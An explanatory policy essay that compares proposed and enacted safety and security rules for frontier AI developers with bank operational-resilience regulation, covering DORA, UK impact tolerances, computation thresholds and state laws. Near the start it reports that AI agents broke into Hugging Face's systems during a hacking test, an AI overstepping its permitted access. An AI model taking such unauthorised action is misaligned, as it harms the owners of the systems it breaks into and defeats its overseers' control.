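# Mandatory security and safety-testing rules for frontier AI models, compared with financial regulation

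## What operational resilience rules require of banks and other critical infrastructure

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Training produces the model's weights, which are billions or more of learned numbers stored in files. Anyone who copies these files and has enough computers can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot retrieve the copy.

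Governments have begun to require frontier developers to secure their models, test them and report incidents. Banks have had similar duties for years, and several 2026 proposals are modelled directly on financial institutions. Whether this makes sense depends on the harm. Theft means that an intruder or an employee copies the model's weights. Misuse means that a person gets the model to help with something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer systems. Unauthorised action means that the model itself does something nobody permitted. This has become a practical worry because developers now run models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models,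 during a test of their hacking skills in July.

A bank's security staff would recognise theft of a model's weights as a data breach. Misuse is more like money laundering, in which the service works as designed but the customer abuses it. Unauthorised action by a model has no good parallel in banking, though the closest is a trading algorithm that runs out of control.

### Capital, conduct and resilience

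"Regulate AI like banks" can mean at least three things. Capital rules require a bank to fund itself partly with its owners' money, so that the owners take losses before the depositors do. Conduct rules govern how firms treat customers and behave in markets, such as what a broker may recommend and what a lender must disclose. Operational resilience rules concern a firm's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption to services others depend on, whether the cause is a hacker, a bad software update or a flooded data centre.

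The reforms that followed the 2008 crisis mainly strengthened banks' finances and gave technology less attention. EU legislators cited this as a reason for *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), usually called the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA. They wrote in its preamble that earlier EU laws had often handled technology risk by setting a capital requirement to cover it, instead of setting rules for protection, detection, containment, recovery and repair. Capital can cover the cost of an outage, but it can't restore payment services.

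That complaint applies more strongly to AI. A capital buffer suits losses that fall on the firm itself, are financial and can be estimated from past experience. The theft of model weights meets none of these conditions well. Most of the damage would fall on people outside the firm, and there is no long record of such thefts from which to calculate a buffer.

There is still a case for financial incentives, since a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to be careful. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told a House committee in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to hold developers liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. But liability is limited by the company's assets and the victims' ability to trace the harm. It also leaves open which precautions the company should take, and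 operational resilience rules mainly deal with precautions.

Existing AI law has closer counterparts to conduct rules than to resilience rules. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, distinguishes rules for "trustworthy AI", which deal with whether a system is safe, fair, transparent and well documented, from resilience rules, which deal with whether a service survives when a system fails. A bank can run an accurate, fair and fully documented AI system and still be unable to operate if its only outside supplier goes down.

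Operational resilience rules are also an imperfect match for frontier AI. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that answers every application on time while its scores become less and less accurate, because the bank has started serving a new kind of customer. Monitoring for outages would not detect the problem. Similarly, when someone misuses a frontier model, the model keeps running and the customer is satisfied, while the harm happens elsewhere. Continuity of service therefore cannot be the goal of an AI regime, but the regime can still adopt the requirements for named people, inventories, tests, reports and oversight of suppliers. Resilience rules can cover theft with little adjustment, since DORA already protects the confidentiality of data as well as its availability.

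### The main parts of DORA

DORA has applied since January 2025. It covers most of the EU's roughly 22,000 financial firms, from banks and insurers to crypto-asset companies and rating agencies, with lighter duties for small firms. In *Testing Requirements in the EU’s Digital Operational Resilience Act*, written before DORA took effect, the law lecturer McCarthy presented it as an example for other sectors.

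**Management of technology risk.** The board, or whoever effectively runs the firm, is ultimately responsible for technology risk. The members have to allocate the budget, approve the audit plans and take regular training so that they understand the risk. Below them, a control function oversees the risk with some independence from the people who run the systems, and internal auditors check the arrangement.

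The firm must list its systems and data, map how they depend on one another, mark the critical ones, and review this record at least once a year. It must limit staff access to what their approved work requires. It must test and record software changes, and build its network so that it can instantly cut off a section when an attack spreads. It must also set alert thresholds that trigger a response, rehearse its recovery plans every year, and conduct a review after any major incident that disrupts its core business. The review must cover, among other things, whether staff followed procedure.

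Most of the operational resilience duties that apply to a bank's payment records would also make sense for model weights. Backups are an exception, because they protect a bank from losing its ledger but give thieves more copies of the weights to target.

**Incident reporting.** A firm must record all technology incidents and classify them by the clients affected, duration, geographical spread, data lost, importance of the services affected and cost. For a major incident, it must send its supervisor an initial notification, an intermediate report when the situation changes and a final report once it has found the root cause. Separate technical standards set the deadlines. Reporting a serious threat that has not yet caused an incident is voluntary. This would be a weakness in rules for frontier AI, because the early warning may well be a model's behaviour in a test, where it causes no harm.

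DORA requires all but the smallest firms to have independent testers, in-house or external, examine the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select more important firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. This is a controlled attack on live systems that imitates the methods of real attackers. McCarthy thinks it is sensible to exempt smaller firms because these exercises are complex and often expensive. All of these tests examine a firm's defences. DORA does not require a test of whether the service, working as intended, could help someone do serious harm. AI rules need such a test, in the form of a dangerous-capability evaluation of the model itself.

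Banks get much of their technology from outside suppliers, and under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) a firm remains responsible for the work it outsources. It must keep a register of its technology contracts. Before signing one, it must consider whether it could replace the supplier and whether it already depends on the same company elsewhere. For critical functions, the contract must give the firm and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit, and the firm must have a tested plan for leaving the supplier.

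Some suppliers serve so many banks that no single bank can manage the risk. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets can designate such a supplier as critical. One of them then oversees the supplier directly and can demand documents, inspect premises and issue recommendations. If the supplier withholds information or blocks an inspection, that authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

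The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow the overseer's recommendations or to explain why it won't, and the daily penalty doesn't apply if it refuses. The overseer can publish the supplier's name if the explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national supervisors can order the banks to stop using the service. The European Union's framework therefore puts pressure on the supplier through its customers, which works because they need a licence. Many of a frontier developer's customers hold no licence that a supervisor could use in this way, so an AI regime that copied the framework would need to add a direct power over the developer to make its recommendations more than advisory.

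**Information sharing** is voluntary. Firms may exchange intelligence about cyber threats within trusted communities if they protect confidential business information and personal data and respect competition policy, according to *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the act. AI developers may want something similar. FedScoop reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government in September 2026 for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations while the industry works out voluntary standards.

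### Britain, the United States and other infrastructure

British regulators specify the outcome and leave firms more choice in how to achieve it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2021) describes a resilient firm as one that prevents disruption as far as practicable, adapts to keep services going, returns to normal promptly and learns from incidents and near misses. The Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, requires each firm to identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the maximum disruption it may allow. In the accompanying supervisory statement, the Authority justified a minimum standard on the grounds that the financial system is interconnected. The UK Treasury can also designate critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the system or confidence in it. Shelby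 notes that commentators expect large cloud and AI providers to be among them. A frontier developer could therefore come under financial oversight in Britain as a supplier to banks, without any new AI law.

The United States has no single act like DORA. Several agencies supervise banks through separate rules, guidance and examinations, and much of this work starts informally. Ovais Rehman Shah's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment, traces the 2021 rule on notifying bank regulators of computer incidents to years of informal coordination. Since 2023 the securities regulator has also required public companies to disclose material cybersecurity risks and how their boards oversee them. A more recent addition is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches under the joint oversight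 of the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

Governments class finance as one sector of critical infrastructure. The EU's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, covers essential and important organisations across many sectors, mostly those above a certain size. Where a financial firm falls under both NIS2 and DORA, DORA takes precedence. In North America, the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards require the companies that run the high-voltage power grid to secure the computers that control it.

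The American counterpart for incident reporting is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA. CISA estimates that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists chemicals, dams, energy, health care, nuclear reactors, water and information technology among the sectors. The information technology sector would probably include the large AI developers. None of the organisations has a duty under the act yet. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) records that CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025. CISA sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review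 there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

### The April 2026 meeting at the US Treasury

A private briefing on 7 April 2026, later reported in the press, linked bank supervision to frontier AI. Anthropic had found in internal tests that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover unknown software flaws faster and in greater numbers than any existing tool or human effort. The model had found thousands across every major operating system and web browser, including one flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of companies supervised access so that they could repair their software.

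On the day Anthropic announced this, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, briefed the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo at the Treasury. The head of JPMorgan Chase was invited but could not attend. FedScoop confirms the broad facts of the meeting. The details come from Shah's commentary and can't be checked against an official account, because the Treasury and the Federal Reserve issued no record, rule or statement.

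Shah thinks this was a mistake. If one of those banks later suffers an attack, a court may have to decide whether its directors ignored a warning, with no document showing what the warning was. He proposes in Notice & Comment that regulators set out in advance when they will call such meetings and who must attend, and that they send each bank a confidential written summary for its board's risk committee. He concedes that officials have reasons to avoid written records, since litigants can demand them and they limit what the agency can do later.

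The meeting also shows the limits of financial supervisors' powers. They could tell banks to prepare for the model, but the decision to hold it back was Anthropic's. "Our mandate is with the financial sector," Bessent told Congress in September. According to Shelby, the joint statement on frontier AI that British authorities issued in May 2026 likewise reinforced their existing expectations of financial firms on governance, software flaws, suppliers and recovery. Placing duties on the developer requires separate rules, and the table pairs the financial instruments with AI versions that partly exist or that reformers have proposed.

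| Financial instrument | What it does in finance | Proposed AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Scope by type of firm, with lighter duties for small ones | Decides who must comply | Thresholds of training computation and developer revenue |
| Impact tolerance | Caps the disruption a firm may allow to an important service | A limit on acceptable harm, or danger thresholds in a developer's written safety framework |
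| Technology risk management under DORA | Makes the board answerable for protecting systems and data | Security duties for model weights, training systems and test environments |
| Yearly testing of critical systems | Finds weaknesses in a firm's own technology | Dangerous-capability evaluation before release, a loose match because it examines the product |
| Threat-led penetration test | Imitates real attackers on live systems | Simulated attacks on the developer's defences, including attempts to steal weights |
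| Major-incident reports | Give supervisors early notice and later a root cause | Reports of theft, serious misuse and unauthorised action by models |
| Oversight of critical third parties | Puts suppliers that many banks share under direct oversight | Oversight of the cloud companies that developers rely on, and of developers as suppliers to others |
| Voluntary sharing of threat intelligence | Lets rivals warn one another within competition rules | Exchange of attack methods and dangerous model behaviour among developers |
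| Resident examiner | Follows one firm continuously, often from its offices | Outside evaluators who work inside a developer |
| Self-regulatory organisation, such as FINRA for US brokers | Writes and enforces industry rules under a public authority | A standards body that developers fund and a government agency supervises |
| Penalties and orders to suspend a service | Compel a firm or its supplier to act | Fines and the power to stop a release |

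## Which frontier AI developers are covered, and by which laws

As of early December 2026, the EU and three American states have passed laws that place duties on companies because they develop frontier models. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 start on 1 January 2027. Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a comparable law.

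### What the computation thresholds measure

All four laws start from the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in the three state laws and 10²⁵ in the EU's.

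Performing 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, which is a lot for a university but not very much for a well-funded start-up. This assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour and about 70 million hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 in training.

The state laws count the total computation used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. They do not count the computation a model uses to answer a question, although many models do better on hard problems when they use more of it.

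### The laws that bind developers

The EU AI Act defines a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which here means large-scale harm from the most capable models, not the collapse of a financial system. The act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model doesn't present such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its size, benchmark results and number of business users.

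These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The rules have no revenue test, so a start-up above the threshold is covered just as Google is if it puts the model on the EU market.

California's law has two tiers. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a written policy on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The others must report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about risk, and publish what the California Assembly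 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls a high-level transparency report.

Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections to the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer.

The New York State Senate's 2025 bill covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computation to train a single frontier model and more than $100 million on computation to train such models in total. It also dealt with knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one to get similar abilities with much less computation. The final version replaced all of this with California's definition, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute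 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains.

New York added a registration requirement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must name the company's main owners and its contacts for the regulator. The developer must renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The Paypers (2026) reports that the state has opened a registration portal and that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's banks and insurers, runs the scheme.

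Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third law built on one template, with definitions and thresholds that closely track the other two. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but certain duties, including outside audits, start on 1 January 2028. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the signed act, also delayed the safety framework until 2028 but required large developers to file a disclosure statement from the first day.

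| Law or bill | Status | Training computation | Money test for heavier duties | Who can change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Applies since 2 August 2025 | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | None | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Applies since 1 January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Legislature |
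| New York RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Same as California | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | Applies from 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | More than 10²⁶ | Same as California | Legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Proposed | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion (large); above $5 billion and at least $10 billion (very large) | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

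Most of the EU duties apply once a developer puts a model on the market. The state laws apply as soon as a developer starts a large enough training run, so they also cover the months when some companies use their best models internally before releasing them.

Britain relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, including when its AI Security Institute tests their models. The government said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. If the Treasury designated a developer as a critical third party, it would do so because of how much banks rely on the developer rather than how dangerous its models are.

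### The federal bill and the dispute over state laws

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. An earlier draft used the familiar $500 million revenue threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaced it with the two tiers in the table, which combine revenue with spending on AI development. Every developer above 10²⁶ operations would have to make basic disclosures, large developers would also need a safety framework and an audit, and very large ones would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

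The spending test is an improvement because companies building frontier models at scale can meet it before they sell much. But the bill requires both conditions, so a laboratory that has spent $5 billion and earned nothing would fall in the lowest tier.

Anthropic has also proposed a draft federal bill, which has no legal force. In an earlier policy framework, from July 2025, the company suggested covering developers with either around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in research or capital spending. A laboratory with no sales would therefore be covered if it spent enough.

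As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute this clause targets. Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published an outline that would make federal law a minimum and let states keep stronger rules. The full text has not been published, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

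*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers in November, so she may not need his support. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The industry's main request has been for federal law to override, or preempt, state AI laws. The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would add about $600 billion to the federal budget through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

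That count is a poor guide to the rules for frontier models, because only three states have frontier laws of this kind. A developer that knows whether it meets California's thresholds will almost always know whether it is covered in New York and Illinois too. The three states differ mainly on reporting deadlines and audits. They have also already made room for federal rules. California's SB 53 lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, and the engrossed Illinois bill extended that option to the whole act. The better argument for preemption is that future state laws need not follow the same template.

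The Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI regulation without a federal statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some broadband funds to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the Commission has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). His argument is strong on the order, because a president can direct federal lawyers and some federal money but cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could override state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1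 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill.

If federal law sets a minimum standard that states may exceed, someone must decide whether a state law is stronger. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 lets states protect bank customers' data more strictly than federal law does, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now decides whether a state law qualifies. The FRONTIER Act could give the Commerce Department the same job for AI. Without a provision like this, developers and states would settle the question in court, one rule at a time.

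California may go further in the meantime. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include state safety standards, licensed outside verifiers, limits on using AI to design its successors, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations have no legal force, and it is unclear whom they would cover. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says the baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies", whereas UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says they would apply to major developers of advanced models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably be the one to sign or veto them.

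### How finance decides who is covered

Financial regulators require a company of any size to get a licence before it takes deposits from the public, and they examine its owners, managers, capital and business plan before granting one. DORA applies to specified types of firm, nearly all of which are already licensed or registered, so the supervisor knows who the firms are before anything goes wrong.

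New York's disclosure statement resembles a licence in that operating without one is unlawful, but the act gives the new office no grounds for turning a developer away. A developer files its details, pays its share and continues operating. The process is closer to registering a company than to authorising a bank, and it applies only to developers that have already passed both thresholds.

Financial rules then scale the duties to the firm's size, which can leave some firms too lightly supervised. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold for stricter supervision of US banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve apply some of the stricter rules from $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion, below the general threshold, when it failed in March 2023. The government decided that the failure threatened the financial system and protected every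 depositor. A Federal Reserve review concluded that the lighter regime had contributed to weak supervision.

Regulators use a score to decide which of the largest banks are globally systemic. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, bases the score on five equally weighted categories: size, connections to other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. Together the categories contain 13 indicators. For each indicator, the supervisor divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with a total score of 130 or more is globally systemic, and a higher score means a larger capital requirement.

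Size alone doesn't determine whether a bank is listed. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. If it has a 1% share in each of the other four categories, its total score is (300 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 100) ÷ 5, or 140, which is enough to be listed. With 0.5% in each, its total would be 100, which is too low. Supervisors can also use their judgement to add a bank.

Because each score is a share of the total, the test keeps up with growth in the industry without being amended. That is attractive for AI, where the largest training runs grow quickly. But a relative measure is wrong for some AI risks, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous when five rivals have released similar models. Researchers at the European Central Bank have also found that some banks respond to the test by shrinking the relevant activities at year-end,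 when supervisors measure them.

### Three invented developers

Consider three companies that sell or release their models in both Europe and the United States.

Alder trained its main model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, earned $8 billion last year and has spent $20 billion on AI development in three years.

Birch has 60 employees. It earned $30 million last year and has spent $400 million in three years. It trained its model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, concentrating on computer code and using a larger model's outputs as training data. The model finds software flaws as well as Alder's.

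Cedar is a software company with $700 million in revenue that has spent $300 million on AI over three years. It takes an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) that another company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Cedar fine-tunes the model with another 10²⁴ operations, making it better at breaking into computers and less likely to refuse requests, and then publishes the new weights.

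| Test | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| California and New York | Covered, heavier duties | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Illinois, engrossed text | Covered, heavier duties | Not covered | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Covered, top tier | Not covered | Unclear, lowest tier at most |
| Revenue above $500 million alone | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
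| Measured hacking ability | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A bank-style score, averaged over several indicators | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

Birch is covered only by the EU's lower threshold. No American law covers it, because it used less computation to reach the same result. If it had used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the state laws would have covered it, but only in the lower tier. It would have had to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but not write a safety framework or describe how it protects its weights.

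Cedar's position depends on small differences in wording. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computation on the model. Cedar used a hundredth of that amount. The engrossed Illinois bill and the FRONTIER Act refer more loosely to someone who trains a frontier model using that much computing power, and both count the original run towards the model's total. A regulator could argue that the total for Cedar's version includes the original 2 × 10²⁶. Cedar would reply that it didn't do that training, and its argument would probably be stronger, but the drafters could remove the doubt with one sentence.

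In the EU, Commission guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Cedar's modification took 0.5% of that computation, well below the threshold, which would be about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations in its case. The original developer remains responsible for the model it released, but it had no control over what Cedar did with a downloaded copy.

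A bank-style score would not help much. If a regulator averaged each developer's measured capability with its share of computation, users, revenue and staff, Birch would score high on capability but so low on everything else that its average would look harmless. Averaging makes sense for banks because their importance builds up across many activities, but one sufficiently dangerous capability should be enough to bring an AI developer under the rules.

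### Computation, revenue or capability

Computation is a practical measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an outsider can check the figure against chip purchases and cloud bills. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the criteria the department must consider when it reviews SB 53's definitions, including whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether others can verify the answer. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the current thresholds as clear and narrow but argues that the definition of a frontier model could be better.

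Computation is only a proxy for danger, and the relationship between the two keeps changing. If developers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A fixed threshold then misses dangerous models. As chips get cheaper and ordinary models get bigger, it also covers more models that are far from the frontier.

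The FRONTIER Act addresses half of this by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce review the thresholds at least every two years, with the power to raise but not lower them. The same clause requires the official to consider improvements in algorithms, which are the main reason a threshold might need to be lowered. Raising the thresholds protects smaller companies from accidental coverage, and the ban on lowering them reassures those companies that no official will suddenly extend the law to them. But the ban also leaves Birch outside the law until Congress acts, even though the bill's stated aim is to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk.

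Because revenue indicates whether a company can afford compliance, low revenue is a fair reason to spare it the cost of a large audit, but not a good one to exempt it from securing a dangerous model. A revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose sales take off in February may stay in the lower tier until the following January. The FRONTIER Act would check the totals every month.

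Measured capability is the most closely tied to harm of the three, and critics of size thresholds have long wanted laws to rely on it more. Newsom objected in 2024 to SB 1047, an earlier California bill, because it targeted large models regardless of their risk. The experts he then commissioned agreed that the law should also consider risk evaluations and how many people use a model, according to Jackson (2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*).

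Using capability as the only test for coverage is circular, though, because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. Regulators would have to apply the law to a developer to find out whether the law should cover it. The result also depends on the tester's skill, and a company that wants to avoid coverage has a reason not to test thoroughly.

Flexible powers also make legal duties harder to predict. The EU can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations, so its rules could cover a future Birch that needs even less computation. But the act gives no weights or passing score for its criteria, so a start-up deciding whether to train a model can't calculate whether it will be designated, the way a bank can calculate its Basel score. An investor may reasonably be reluctant to fund a company whose legal duties depend on an official's later judgement.

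The tests are best used for different purposes. A fairly low computation threshold can determine who must register and run some basic evaluations, as a cheap substitute for the bank licence. The evaluation results can then determine who owes the expensive security duties. Revenue should affect only the paperwork and fees. A regulator should be able to designate a model below the threshold if it publishes its criteria and reasons and, except in an emergency, gives the developer time to comply. For a company like Cedar, the trigger should be the release of a modified model with new dangerous abilities, however little computation the modification took.

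California has the next opportunity to move in this direction. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. In SB 53, the legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

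## Setting the limit of acceptable harm

British financial regulators mainly express the limit of acceptable harm as a length of time. Each firm works out how long a service can be down before the consequences become intolerable, and must be able to restore it before then. The EU's rules for frontier models instead use levels of capability that a model may not reach without adequate safeguards.

### The UK procedure for a bank's payment service

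Large British banks answer to two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority focuses on the safety of the bank and the stability of the financial system. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) focuses mainly on customers and markets, and *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* sets out its binding rules. Both require the same steps, illustrated here with an invented bank called Dunmore.

Dunmore starts by identifying its important business services. Each must deliver something specific to an identifiable user outside the firm. Sending same-day payments for business customers qualifies, but "business banking" is too broad, and payroll doesn't count because it serves only Dunmore's own staff. The list should be fairly short so that the board can decide where to spend money.

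Next, Dunmore sets an impact tolerance for each service. It assumes that payments have stopped, regardless of cause or likelihood, and works out the consequences hour by hour on its busiest day. After two hours, customers are annoyed. After six, house purchases fall through and some companies can't pay their staff. After eight, other banks that were expecting the payments start to run short of money. Dunmore therefore chooses six hours for the FCA's purposes and eight for the Prudential Regulation Authority's. It may concentrate on the shorter limit if it can show that it has considered both.

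The limit also needs a daily cut-off, because payments have due dates. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expects the financial system to be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in severe but plausible scenarios (*Financial Stability in Focus*, 2024). If Dunmore's service fails at 2 p.m. and recovers at 7.30 p.m., it meets the six-hour limit but misses a 6 p.m. close. Dunmore therefore sets its tolerance at six hours or the close of the day, whichever comes first. It also counts the service as disrupted whenever the service handles less than 70% of normal volume.

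The bank then maps the people, processes, technology, premises and information behind the service, including those of its suppliers. Dunmore finds that every payment passes through a fraud-screening model run by an outside company, and that the bank switched off its own rule-based screening software last year.

Finally, the firm tests whether it could recover in time. The FCA lists scenarios to consider, including corrupted data, absent staff and failed suppliers. The Prudential Regulation Authority suggests drawing on past incidents, including those at other firms. One possible example is TSB's 2018 move to a new IT platform, which disrupted all of its branches and a significant proportion of its 5.2 million customers. Dunmore tests three scenarios, each starting at 9 a.m.

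| Scenario | Time to recover | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data centre loses power | 2 hours | Pass | None |
| Fraud-screening supplier goes down | 9 hours | Fail | Bring back the old screening rules as a backup |
| Attacker corrupts payment records | 14 hours | Fail | Keep hourly copies on a separate network |

Dunmore must make the repairs and test again. It doesn't have to survive extreme events such as a national power failure, but the Prudential Regulation Authority wants firms to test some scenarios in which they expect to fail. The board must then judge whether that failure is acceptable and explain its reasoning to supervisors. If Dunmore misses its tolerance in a real incident, the Financial Conduct Authority expects the firm to report it.

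### Risk tiers in the EU code and at OpenAI

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk, which in the act means the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, drafted by independent experts as part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, sets out how to do this. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the code is voluntary and that developers can show compliance in other ways.

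A developer that signs must first identify the severe risks its model could pose. The code requires every signatory to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer writes scenarios for each risk and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, partly by testing the model for dangerous capabilities.

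It then defines tiers of risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. METR's sample wording for cyberattacks places a model in the unacceptable tier if it can carry out attacks of a specified sophistication on its own. "Unacceptable" here means unacceptable without adequate safeguards, so a developer may still release such a model if it has them.

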